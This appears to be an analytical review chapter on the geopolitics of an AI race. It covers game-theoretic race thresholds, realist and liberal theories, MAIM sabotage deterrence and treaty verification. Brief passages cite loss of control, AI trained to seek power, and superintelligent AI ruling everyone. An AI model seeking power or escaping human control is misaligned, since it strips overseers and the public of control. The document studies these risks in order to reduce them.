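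Another of their examples shows how fear of a rival can lead a state to race. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control and endangering humanity. If it abstains, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than loss of control. It therefore builds, because 10 percent is the smaller risk. But if China had the same 10 percent chance of losing control, abstaining would carry only a 2 percent risk of loss of control. Building raises that risk to 10 percent, for Americans as well as everyone else. The United States would do better to abstain if it considered Chinese domination less than about 44 percent as bad as losing control.

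### How bad a catastrophe must be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, turned that comparison into a threshold. Their paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and the result depends on these quantities:

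| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W | The winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. |
| C | The cost of loss of control. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states. |
| Δ | The capability gap between the leading state and the other. |
| σ | Technological uncertainty. When it is high, a given lead counts for less. |
| s | The safety level, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A racer that wins therefore has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. |
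| B | The boost from racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ. |
| P | A state's chance of winning when both choose alike. For the leader it is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). |

(Here exp(B) means 2.718 raised to the power B.) If two states are equally capable, P is 0.5. With σ set at 0.1, the boost is 0.15/0.1, or 1.5. A state that races while its rival pauses then raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent, and the rival's chance falls to 18 percent.

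To decide, a state weighs the better chance of winning against the added chance of catastrophe. Setting the expected values of racing and pausing equal and solving for C gives two thresholds. Beside a pausing rival, a state should pause if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − exp(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

and beside a racing rival, it should pause if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (exp(B) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

Both thresholds rise with the winner's advantage and with the boost from racing, and fall as the state's own chance of winning improves. With W at 1, so that the winner takes everything, they come to about 1.59 and 8.86 times the value of a safe win. Applying the model to three values of C gives our state these payoffs:

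| | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| We race, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| We pause, rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When C is below 1.59, racing is always better, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When C is between 1.59 and 8.86, they are in a trust game. A state that puts C at 2 should pause only if it is at least 79 percent confident that its rival will pause too. If it puts C at 4, the threshold falls to 31 percent. Above 8.86, a state should pause even if it is sure its rival will race.

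If the loser keeps something, less is at stake and the thresholds fall. With W at 0.7, they are about 0.81 and 5.91. More uncertainty also lowers them. With W back at 1 and σ at 0.2, they are 0.76 and 2.16, because racing then raises the chance of winning only to 68 percent.

### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "worlds" by which outcomes are stable. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, they may both race or both pause, depending on what each expects the other to do. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, which can arise only when one state is well ahead, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

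Suppose W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2, and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both sides made the same choice. The leader prefers to pause even if its rival races, although this cuts its chance of winning to 62 percent. The laggard has little to lose, and racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for this reaction, reporting that people who fall behind take more risks.

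A clear lead can also help states hold back. If both states put C at 4, the same leader and laggard both pause, while two equally capable states would first have to trust each other. In this model, the incentive to race is strongest when states are nearly equal. The small gap that Abiri found between American and Chinese chatbots in early 2025 is therefore not reassuring, though it is weak evidence.

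### Where framing could enter

States act on what they believe about W and C. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. This is weaker evidence than they suggest. In one poll, 61 percent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. That measures how many people see a danger, but the model depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing to a rival. The likelihood of catastrophe is already part of s.

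The paper doesn't discuss framing, so applying its model to framing is an interpretation. National-interest framing that names the rival as the threat would probably raise W, because it makes defeat seem worse. Shared-risk framing would probably raise C. For two equal states with σ at 0.1, the thresholds for C are 2.59W − 1 and 9.86W − 1. A government that puts C at 1.2 should race if it believes the winner takes everything, but it is in a trust game if it puts W at 0.7. Fearing defeat less could therefore move it out of the race, even if its view of how bad a catastrophe would be stayed the same. A speech warning that AI could kill everyone and that the enemy must therefore not get it first may raise both W and C, and leave the government where it started.

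C is the cost to the state itself, so neither government has to care about foreigners to have a reason to hold back. But both have to be persuaded that C is high enough. If Washington puts C at 4 and Beijing puts it at 1, Beijing will race whatever Washington does. Washington can predict this and should race too, since 4 is below the upper threshold of 8.86. American officials could therefore become much more worried about AI without changing what they do. If they put C at 10, the United States would pause while China raced. Abraham and colleagues likewise find a basis for cooperation only when both countries judge the risks to exceed the advantage of being first, and they list differing perceptions among the factors their model omits.

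### Problems with the thresholds

Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent risk and justify it with surveys in which the median forecast of human extinction was often about 5 percent, but between 38 and 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes about as bad. If racing gave the same boost but carried only a 5 percent risk, the thresholds would rise from 1.59 and 8.86 to about 6.8 and 32. The model doesn't allow that combination, because s determines both the danger of racing and the speed gained. With s at 0.95, the boost shrinks too, and the thresholds are about 2.9 and 5.2. Someone who thinks racing is fast and fairly safe would have much less reason to pause than the paper implies.

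The states also choose only once and, in the paper's version, share a single value of C. A more serious difficulty is that when both states "pause", the result is closer to a careful race than to a moratorium. They go on developing AI with perfect safety until one of them has a harmless superintelligence, so each keeps an even chance of a safe victory.

The upper threshold depends on a pausing state still having an 18 percent chance of finishing first against a racing rival. If it does finish first, there is no catastrophe, so pausing lowers the overall risk from 15 to about 12.3 percent. That reduction is worth the sacrifice if C is large enough. Under a real moratorium, a state that stopped would have no chance of finishing first. If its rival was then certain to succeed, the risk would be 15 percent whether one state raced or both did, so no value of C could make stopping alone worthwhile.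 A trust game would replace Safe Harmony.

The lower threshold would remain, but it would depend on how much a state values a world in which nobody has superintelligence. If the state values that world halfway between total defeat and total victory, mutual restraint is stable when C is at least 2.33. If it values that world four-fifths of the way from defeat to victory, a C of 0.33 is enough. A state content with its position therefore has much more reason to accept a moratorium than one that expects to gain from overturning the balance of power.

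### Does one side's restraint change the other's?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players deciding when to deploy AGI, each expecting the other to deploy if it waits. Both would suffer the same catastrophe whoever deployed first, so it doesn't affect their decision about timing. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy despite an expected overall loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Smaller accidents wouldn't stop the race either, because the prize for winning would remain. Tan proposes either a penalty that falls only on whoever deploys unsafely, or giving the loser part of the prize.

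This seems to contradict Abraham and colleagues, but Tan points out that they model a choice made before a race starts. Tan assumes that the race is already under way, that the winner takes nearly everything, and that the rival will accelerate. If any of those assumptions is wrong, a larger danger may matter after all.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, drop the last of them. They model two companies, though they say the model may also apply to states. A company that stops keeps earning from the technology it has already built, and beyond a certain level of risk each would stop if the other did. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that level, because a company that stops there knows its rival will follow. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster.

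Trust matters too, because a company may fear that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, the companies may stop immediately or race to the end, and when it is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection doesn't always help, because at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

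*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same two economists, models companies that can pause and resume while safety research catches up. If the risk of disaster is low, the only equilibrium is a race. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research advances quickly, and harder when companies can hide what they have built. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, similarly finds that accumulating existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

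Openness helps in these models but does harm in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's, because the players learn different things. The teams in their model learn how close their rivals are, which tempts them to cut back on safety, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies learn whether a rival has stopped, which lets them stop too. Inspectors in a data centre might well reveal both how close a rival is and whether it has stopped.

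Some heads of AI companies talk as if they were in a trust game. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such statements are easy to make, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma could make them too, since it also prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. A better test would be whether a company held back once it was confident that its rivals had.

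## How do realists explain the priority of national security?

In the race models, a state's choice depends heavily on how much it fears defeat, and the models take that fear as given. Realists, who study international politics as a struggle for power and security, trace the fear to the lack of any authority above states. They think this would make governments wary of one another even if all of them were decent.

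### Anarchy, self-help and distrust

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the argument its best-known form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). A shopkeeper can call the police if a neighbour threatens him, but a government has nobody to call. Waltz called this lack of a common ruler anarchy. Under anarchy, each state has to protect itself, which he called self-help, and a state that neglects its defences may lose its independence. Security comes first because a state without independence can't be sure of keeping anything else it values.

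In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer stressed that great powers, which can all hurt each other, cannot be sure what the others intend now or will intend under their next leader. Prudent governments therefore plan for what a rival could do. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) apply this reasoning to superintelligence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They write that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use it only for peaceful purposes. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, explains that such a promise is hard to make credible because the foreign pressure that normally holds states to their word would stop working once the US had overwhelming power.

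Waltz and Mearsheimer disagreed about how much power a state needs to be secure. Defensive realists such as Waltz think moderate power is safest, because they expect a state that seeks dominance to frighten others into combining against it. Offensive realists such as Mearsheimer think a state is safest when it dominates, and they expect it to seize a good opportunity to do so. Defensive realists would therefore predict fierce resistance to any state that tried to build superintelligence alone, while offensive realists would predict that the leading states will try anyway, unless trying looks too dangerous.

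### When one state's safety frightens another

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. Distrust alone doesn't produce an arms race. If castles were the only military technology, two suspicious states could each build one and feel safe without threatening the other. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether rivals can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence.

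| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can't tell the two apart | Doubly dangerous. Each state arms to be safe and looks like an aggressor. | Arming alarms the other side, but both can often become safe at once. |
| Rivals can tell the two apart | Aggression may pay, but peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, and aggressors give warning. | Doubly stable. States can buy defences that threaten nobody. |

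Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage matter as much as which one actually has it. In 1914 European generals thought the attacker had the advantage and rushed to mobilize, but trenches and machine guns favoured the defender.

The evidence on whether AI favours attack or defence is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that tools that find software flaws help both engineers who repair them and hackers who exploit them. It also cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think AI often favours the attacker, but *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the overall balance unclear and contentious. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025)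 doubts that an overall verdict is useful. The term "offence-defence balance" can refer to the likelihood of conflict, the extent of the damage or the difficulty of an attack, and a change in one need not change the others.

It also matters who is attacking whom. An advantage for attackers in biology mostly helps terrorists, since a state that released a contagious disease could expect it to spread to its own people. That gives the United States and China a common enemy more than a reason to fear each other. Between nuclear powers, the important question is whether AI could let one disarm the other, perhaps by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that it probably couldn't. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons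 at random and keep their controls off any network, while the attacker can't rehearse the strike under real conditions. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND warns that a groundless fear of such a strike could still provoke a war.

Telling attack from defence is harder with AI than with most weapons. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military systems are often almost identical, so a state can disguise military work as commercial work. An inspection thorough enough to find the difference could expose industrial secrets and military weaknesses. Officials also can't count AI as easily as they count missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that two governments could therefore both go to war expecting to win.

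AI therefore belongs in the top row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive capabilities can't be told apart, but whether offense or defense has the advantage is still an open question. Vaynman and Volpe want to move AI to the row where the two can be distinguished, through a cartel of leading states and companies, which would require military AI to carry verifiable markers or run on distinct hardware. That might work for drones, but it would help less with superintelligence, because the system a rival fears most might be a general one in a civilian laboratory.

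A government can also choose protections that don't threaten anyone. Mueller recommends better ways to trace cyberattacks and measures that help a country's AI industry survive them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) builds a national strategy around such resilience as an alternative to an all-out race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reduce the risk of preventive war by showing restraint, although Mueller expects foreign audiences to notice mainly what confirms their suspicions.

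The alternative is to assume the worst about a rival, which may make it come true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race, because the rival may conclude that it has no other protection. They saw little sign that China was racing to AGI in 2025. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, still finds that China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that's right, American officials who race because they believe China is racing may prompt China to start.

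### Deals that help the rival more

Even a deal that benefits both sides may fail if it benefits the rival more. Joseph Grieco, a realist, expressed this concern about relative gains in a 1988 article with the formula

U = V − k(W − V)

where U is the value a state puts on a deal, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is its sensitivity to gaps between them. (W has a different meaning here from the one it had in the race models.) Suppose a deal gives us 3 and our partner 5. If k is 2, then U = 3 − 2 × (5 − 3) = −1, and we refuse a deal that would have left us better off. With a k of 1, U would be 1 and we would accept.

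A small transfer can overcome the refusal. If our partner gives us 0.2 from its gain, we get 3.2 and it gets 4.8, which raises U to zero. Any larger transfer makes the deal attractive. Grieco expected states to use such compensation to keep gains balanced.

Joseph Grieco thought that k, a state's sensitivity to its partner gaining more than it does, was higher between long-time adversaries than between allies, and higher where gains easily become military power. For both reasons, k should be high for the United States and China in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies a very high k.

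Two political scientists, Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell, answered Grieco in 1991. Snidal argued that relative gains matter most when there are only two states and much less when there are many. In the example above, we fall 2 behind our partner. But if nine other states gain nothing from the deal, we still gain much more than the other ten states' average of 0.5. If we refused, our partner could make the same bargain with another state. This argument offers limited reassurance about AI, where two states lead, though neither can entirely ignore the rest.

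Powell's reply is more useful here. In his model, states care only about their own gains, but a state that gains more may later use its advantage to attack. States therefore have to worry about a rival gaining more if war would do them little damage, but they can accept unequal deals if war is so destructive that nobody would start one. The sensitivity to relative gains that Grieco built into states' preferences comes instead from military technology. For AI, this leads back to Fearon's argument. If nuclear deterrence survives, a rival that gains somewhat more from AI still can't conquer a nuclear power, so Washington and Beijing can tolerate an uneven bargain, but they can't if superintelligence would make conquest easy.

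Grieco's formula also shows how a shared danger can make a deal worthwhile. Suppose the deal spares both countries a catastrophe and is worth an extra 4 to each. Our gain rises to 7 and our partner's to 9, but the gap is still 2, so U rises from −1 to 3. An equal benefit to both sides raises U by its full amount, however sensitive they are to relative gains. Realists therefore have no reason to dismiss a common danger, though a small one won't outweigh a large gap in power.

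### Realists after the bomb

Even a state preoccupied with relative gains has a reason to avoid human extinction, because no state would gain on another. Several realists went further and argued that nuclear weapons had undermined the case for the nation-state. John Herz, who coined the term "security dilemma", argued in 1957 that people had accepted the authority of territorial states because fortified borders protected them. Since bombers and missiles could pass over those borders, he argued, the state had lost its main justification. Morgenthau, who defined the national interest in terms of power, wrote in the 1960s that the nation-state was obsolete because it could no longer protect its citizens' lives.

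In *Glimmer of a New Leviathan* (2003), the historian Campbell Craig argued that the danger of thermonuclear war led Morgenthau, and more hesitantly the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, towards the idea of an authority above states. Niebuhr had earlier called world government an illusion. Waltz, by contrast, argued that nuclear weapons made war between great powers so plainly ruinous that anarchy could be fairly safe.

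Deudney's *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* divides the wider debate into three schools. What he calls the repair school treats nuclear weapons as one more weapon to master. Reformers accept international anarchy and rely on deterrence, stabilized by arms control. Revolutionaries, whose views his chapter sets out, think states can no longer provide security and world politics must change fundamentally, though some reject a world state because it could become tyrannical. *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* extends the revolutionary argument to every human-made threat to survival and argues that security should now mean the survival of humanity.

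Deudney's strongest evidence is about nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests, so a large nuclear attack might destroy the attacker even if the victim never fired back. Loss of control over AI is dangerous in the same way, since a state could destroy itself by building a system it couldn't control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that superintelligence could end anarchy, with either the state that controlled it or the AI itself ruling everyone.

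The analogy weakens when leaders have to predict the result. A president can be fairly sure that a massive nuclear strike would end badly, but may believe that American engineers will keep control of a superintelligence. A realist who shares that belief could recommend racing to build it.

The history of the Cold War also fits poorly with the revolutionaries' view. The superpowers responded to the danger by building tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and Deudney acknowledges that revolutionary ideas were marginal for most of the period. In 1968 Herz himself conceded that the territorial state had proved more durable than he had expected. Even a state that accepts that self-help has become dangerous may have no safe way to abandon it, because if it disarms first, it depends on every other state to follow.

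### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a way to restrain states without requiring them to trust each other, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Katzke and Futerman saw a rival's attack on an unfinished superintelligence project as a danger, and MAIM would use the same threat as a deterrent. Sabotage is feasible because the data centres are large and hard to hide and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. If each side knows this, neither has much reason to rush to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see MAIM as a form of defensive realism.

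Sabotage could escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes. The most likely provocation would be AI systems carrying out AI research without people, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss in advance what they would consider intolerable and to let each other verify what they are doing. They also advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as an escalation.

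The threat has to come early because retaliation may be impossible later. Tan compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state considers a first strike. If we leave out the cost of launching it, the prize must be worth more than

(1 − π) × D / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy and D is the damage from retaliation. With D at 1,000, the prize must exceed 1,000 if the strike has a 50 percent chance of success and 9,000 if it has a 10 percent chance. Doubling D doubles both figures, so more terrible weapons make attack less tempting. Tan sees no equivalent after one side has AGI under its control, because the loser would have no second strike. MAIM avoids this problem by relying on attack before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

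That makes MAIM riskier than mutual assured destruction, under which a state that does nothing stays safe. A state that sees its rival getting close under MAIM must choose between attacking and accepting possible domination.

Critics also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a state from continuing its project. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues object that a state that stops voluntarily loses about as much as one whose project a rival sabotages, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting the project would cost money and slow it down, and that a state that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. Their reply shows that threats could slow a determined state, but not that they would stop it.

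Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to delay superintelligence at best. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge data centres, and then there may be no obvious target. If AI improves cyber defence, missile strikes could be the only option left, and a state might bomb the wrong building. Rival governments must also believe that superintelligence is dangerous or decisive, or they won't understand why anyone would attack a data centre over it. And a state preparing its AI to defeat a powerful enemy might train it to seek power. Still, they don't reject deterrence, because a race could also lead to nuclear war, and a delay would give safety researchers time.

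Delaney tried to estimate the probability of each step in the proposal. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that also holds, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These figures are personal judgements, and Delaney notes that the last estimate would be too high if the United States behaved as offensive realists expect. Halving that estimate would lower the overall chance to about 13 percent.

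MAIM also conflicts with the resilience strategies. Frelinger and Mueller want an AI industry that could survive an attack, while MAIM works only if such attacks would succeed. A government can't fully pursue both, and it can't choose between them on realist grounds alone.

### What realists should expect from AI talks

Realists expect governments to agree most easily on steps that don't change the balance of power. The United States and China could open a channel for reporting AI accidents, or cooperate to keep dangerous systems from terrorists, without either falling behind. They could also sign a vague declaration about humanity's common future, of the kind Kennan discounted.

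Limits on the most advanced systems should be much harder to negotiate. The leading state will resist giving up its lead, and its rival will resist any limit that makes the lead permanent, as the Soviet Union did when it rejected the American Baruch Plan for atomic energy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean.

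Realists expect limits on AI to be more likely when the two sides are roughly equal, when the side that is ahead offers compensation, or when both come to believe that neither could control what it is building. Describing AI as a shared risk could encourage that belief, but only by changing what officials think about their own country's survival. Realists would find it hardest to explain a state that thought it could win the race safely, had no fear of sabotage, and still accepted inspections and gave up its lead for the sake of people in other countries.

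## How do liberal theories explain when rivals cooperate?

Liberal theories of international politics, like realist ones, start from anarchy, but Oye (1985) pointed out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that relations among states include arms control and tariff truces as well as arms races and trade wars. Liberals explain this variety by the institutions states build, the politics inside each country, and the experts governments consult.

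### What institutions offer selfish states

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) assumed that governments pursue their own interests and distinguished cooperation from harmony. Two countries are in harmony if each one's policy happens to suit the other, as when both fund AI safety research for their own reasons. They cooperate when they adjust policies that would otherwise clash, for example by both limiting their largest training runs. Cooperation in this sense doesn't require friendship.

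Keohane thought many useful deals fail because governments can't tell whether a rival will honour an agreement, so they may refuse one that the rival meant to keep. He compared this to the market for used cars, where buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one offer a low price for either, so owners of good cars keep them.

International regimes, meaning the rules and procedures that states accept in a given field, reduce this uncertainty. They give governments a standard for judging each other's conduct, arrangements for monitoring it, and regular contact between officials. They also group issues, so a government that gives way on one point can gain something on another. Regimes have no police, so members have to punish violations themselves.

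Secrecy is a handicap in negotiation. American officials complained that their government leaked "like a sieve", but Keohane pointed out that foreigners find an open government's promises easier to believe. Openness may help less in AI, because private companies hold most of the facts a rival would want to check.

### The value of playing again

In a single prisoner's dilemma, both sides cheat. If they expect to meet again, each can retaliate later if the other cheats. Axelrod (2006), in *The evolution of cooperation*, reported computer tournaments in which the most robust strategy began by cooperating and then copied the opponent's previous move.

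The arithmetic is simplest for a harsher strategy, permanent retaliation, in which a state cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again. It uses four quantities:

- T, the temptation, is what a state gets in a round when it cheats and the other doesn't.
- R, the reward, is what each gets when both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, is what each gets when both cheat.
- δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a state values the next round compared with this one. It is low if the state is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

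Cooperating forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth T now and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore stable if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T at 5, R at 3 and P at 1, δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5, for restraint to last. Meeting this threshold doesn't guarantee restraint, because two states that expect each other to cheat can go on cheating forever, however patient they are.

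Faster detection makes cooperation easier to sustain. With the same payoffs, if a cheater receives T for k rounds before being caught, cooperation requires δ^k to be at least 0.5. The minimum δ rises from 0.5 to 0.71 if detection takes two rounds and to 0.84 if it takes four. A government with a δ of 0.8 would therefore keep an agreement if inspectors caught cheating within three rounds, but break it if they took four. Accuracy also matters because, under permanent retaliation, a single false accusation ends the agreement. This is one reason to prefer a more forgiving strategy.

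### When the game can end

In a 1985 article, *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane noted that trading partners can rarely eliminate each other or change the game in one move, while a successful surprise attack might do either. Gaining a decisive lead in AI would be another such move.

Suppose cheating has a chance d of producing a lead so great that the cheater gets T in every later round and never faces retaliation. The condition becomes

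δ × (1 − d) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

so a chance of a decisive lead has the same effect as caring less about the future. With the earlier payoffs and a δ of 0.9, cheating pays once d exceeds 44 percent. If d exceeds 50 percent, even a perfectly patient state would cheat. A government that expects AI to improve gradually can rely on retaliation to keep its rival honest, but one that expects a sudden leap can't.

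An irreversible catastrophe also ends the repetition. In the example, a state with a δ of 0.55 would keep the agreement. But if each round carried a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that ended everything, whatever the two states did, its δ would fall to 0.495 and it would cheat. If cheating itself caused the catastrophe, nobody would be left to retaliate.

But in that case the cheater would die too, and as in the race models, a large enough danger turns the dilemma into a trust game. So the prospect of catastrophe weakens reciprocity as a reason to cooperate but may strengthen self-interest as one. Which effect is larger depends on whether the state thinks its own conduct creates the danger.

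Governments can also divide an agreement into small steps, so that neither side gains much by cheating on any one of them. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, recommends starting with exchanges on safety evaluation, exercises that simulate AI failures, common definitions, and communication about incidents. Xiao worries that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning system for an attack. A reliable channel would help prevent that mistake even if it didn't build trust. Xiao also hopes that familiarity between experts would gradually make the governments less suspicious. This is plausible, but Xiao offers no evidence for it from AI.

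### Deals that must pass at home

The discussion so far has treated each state's preferences as fixed. In *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997), the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik argued that these preferences should be explained first. A government represents some groups in its society more than others, and what it wants abroad depends on which groups those are. A government that listens mainly to AI companies and chip makers will bring different demands to a negotiation from one that listens to people worried about their jobs or safety. Its policy can therefore change when different groups gain influence, even if the balance of power between states stays the same.

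Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with their foreign counterparts and also with their own legislators, ministries and interest groups. Each country has what Putnam called a win-set, the set of agreements that would pass at home, and a deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap.

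Suppose two states are negotiating a ceiling on the size of AI training runs. One could get approval at home for a ceiling of 3 to 8 times the size of today's largest run, and the other could get approval for 6 to 12 times. They can agree on any ceiling from 6 to 8 times. If companies in the second country persuade its legislators to reject any ceiling below 9 times, no deal is possible, even if both leaders want one.

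A small win-set can also help a negotiator, who may get 7.5 by truthfully reporting that parliament will reject anything lower. But the negotiator may promise something that parliament then refuses, which Putnam called involuntary defection. In the United States a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and in 1999 the Senate rejected a nuclear test ban that President Clinton had signed three years earlier. China's leaders face no such vote, though they still need ministries and companies to carry out what they sign.

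Domestic groups and foreign governments can each hear what a leader tells the other. An American president who promotes an AI agreement at home as a way to keep China behind may win senators' support but lose Beijing's. Presenting AI as a shared risk avoids this problem because the same argument can work in both capitals, but it helps only if domestic groups believe the danger affects them.

### Experts who change what governments want

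Officials often don't know what their country's interest is in a technical matter, so they ask people who claim to know. In 1992 Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognized expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. He had earlier found that Mediterranean governments supported pollution control more strongly once marine scientists had gained posts in their administrations. Other scholars have applied the idea to the ozone treaty.

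Emanuel Adler's study, published in the same year, examines nuclear arms control, which is a closer parallel to AI. Around 1960, American analysts at RAND, Harvard and MIT developed the argument that two enemies could both become safer by limiting weapons that made a first strike tempting. Several of them advised or joined the Kennedy administration, and some debated the idea with Soviet scientists at unofficial conferences. The argument implied that missile defences could be dangerous, because they might encourage their owner to attack. The Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin rejected this in 1967, but in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defences. The experts had offered each government a different account of what made its own citizens safe, without asking it to care more about foreigners.

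Experts were probably only part of the cause. Missile defences were also expensive and unreliable, and Soviet leaders had reason to stop an American system that might have outperformed theirs. Adler's case is strongest where he shows how the idea spread from seminars to government offices.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings since 2023 between prominent Chinese and Western scientists, may play the same role. Participants at the 2024 meeting in Venice included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who has chaired a committee advising the Chinese government on AI governance. They called for work on ways for states to verify that others are keeping an agreement.

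That call has since appeared in research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) both cite the Venice meeting as evidence of the need. But both papers include among their authors staff of the Safe AI Forum, which organizes the Dialogues, and Bengio is an author of the second, so the network was largely citing itself. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board also issued a brief on verifying advanced AI, though the idea could have reached the UN in many ways.

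There is little clear public evidence that the Dialogues changed a government's policy. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Many scientists wanted this, but the United States had already adopted that policy in 2022. Private advice may leave no public record. Haas also expected experts to have the most influence when officials were uncertain and the experts agreed. Officials are uncertain about AI, but experts still disagree about whether superintelligence is near and whether anyone could control it.

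### What verification would need

Harack and colleagues examined which agreements states could verify under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could spread training across many small data centres, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that treaties might also have to cover.

| Kind of agreement | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
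|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing what is known about AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources | A joint project with an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting dangerous computations and responding | No | Maybe |
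| Regulate data centres | Rules on training and using large models | No | Yes |
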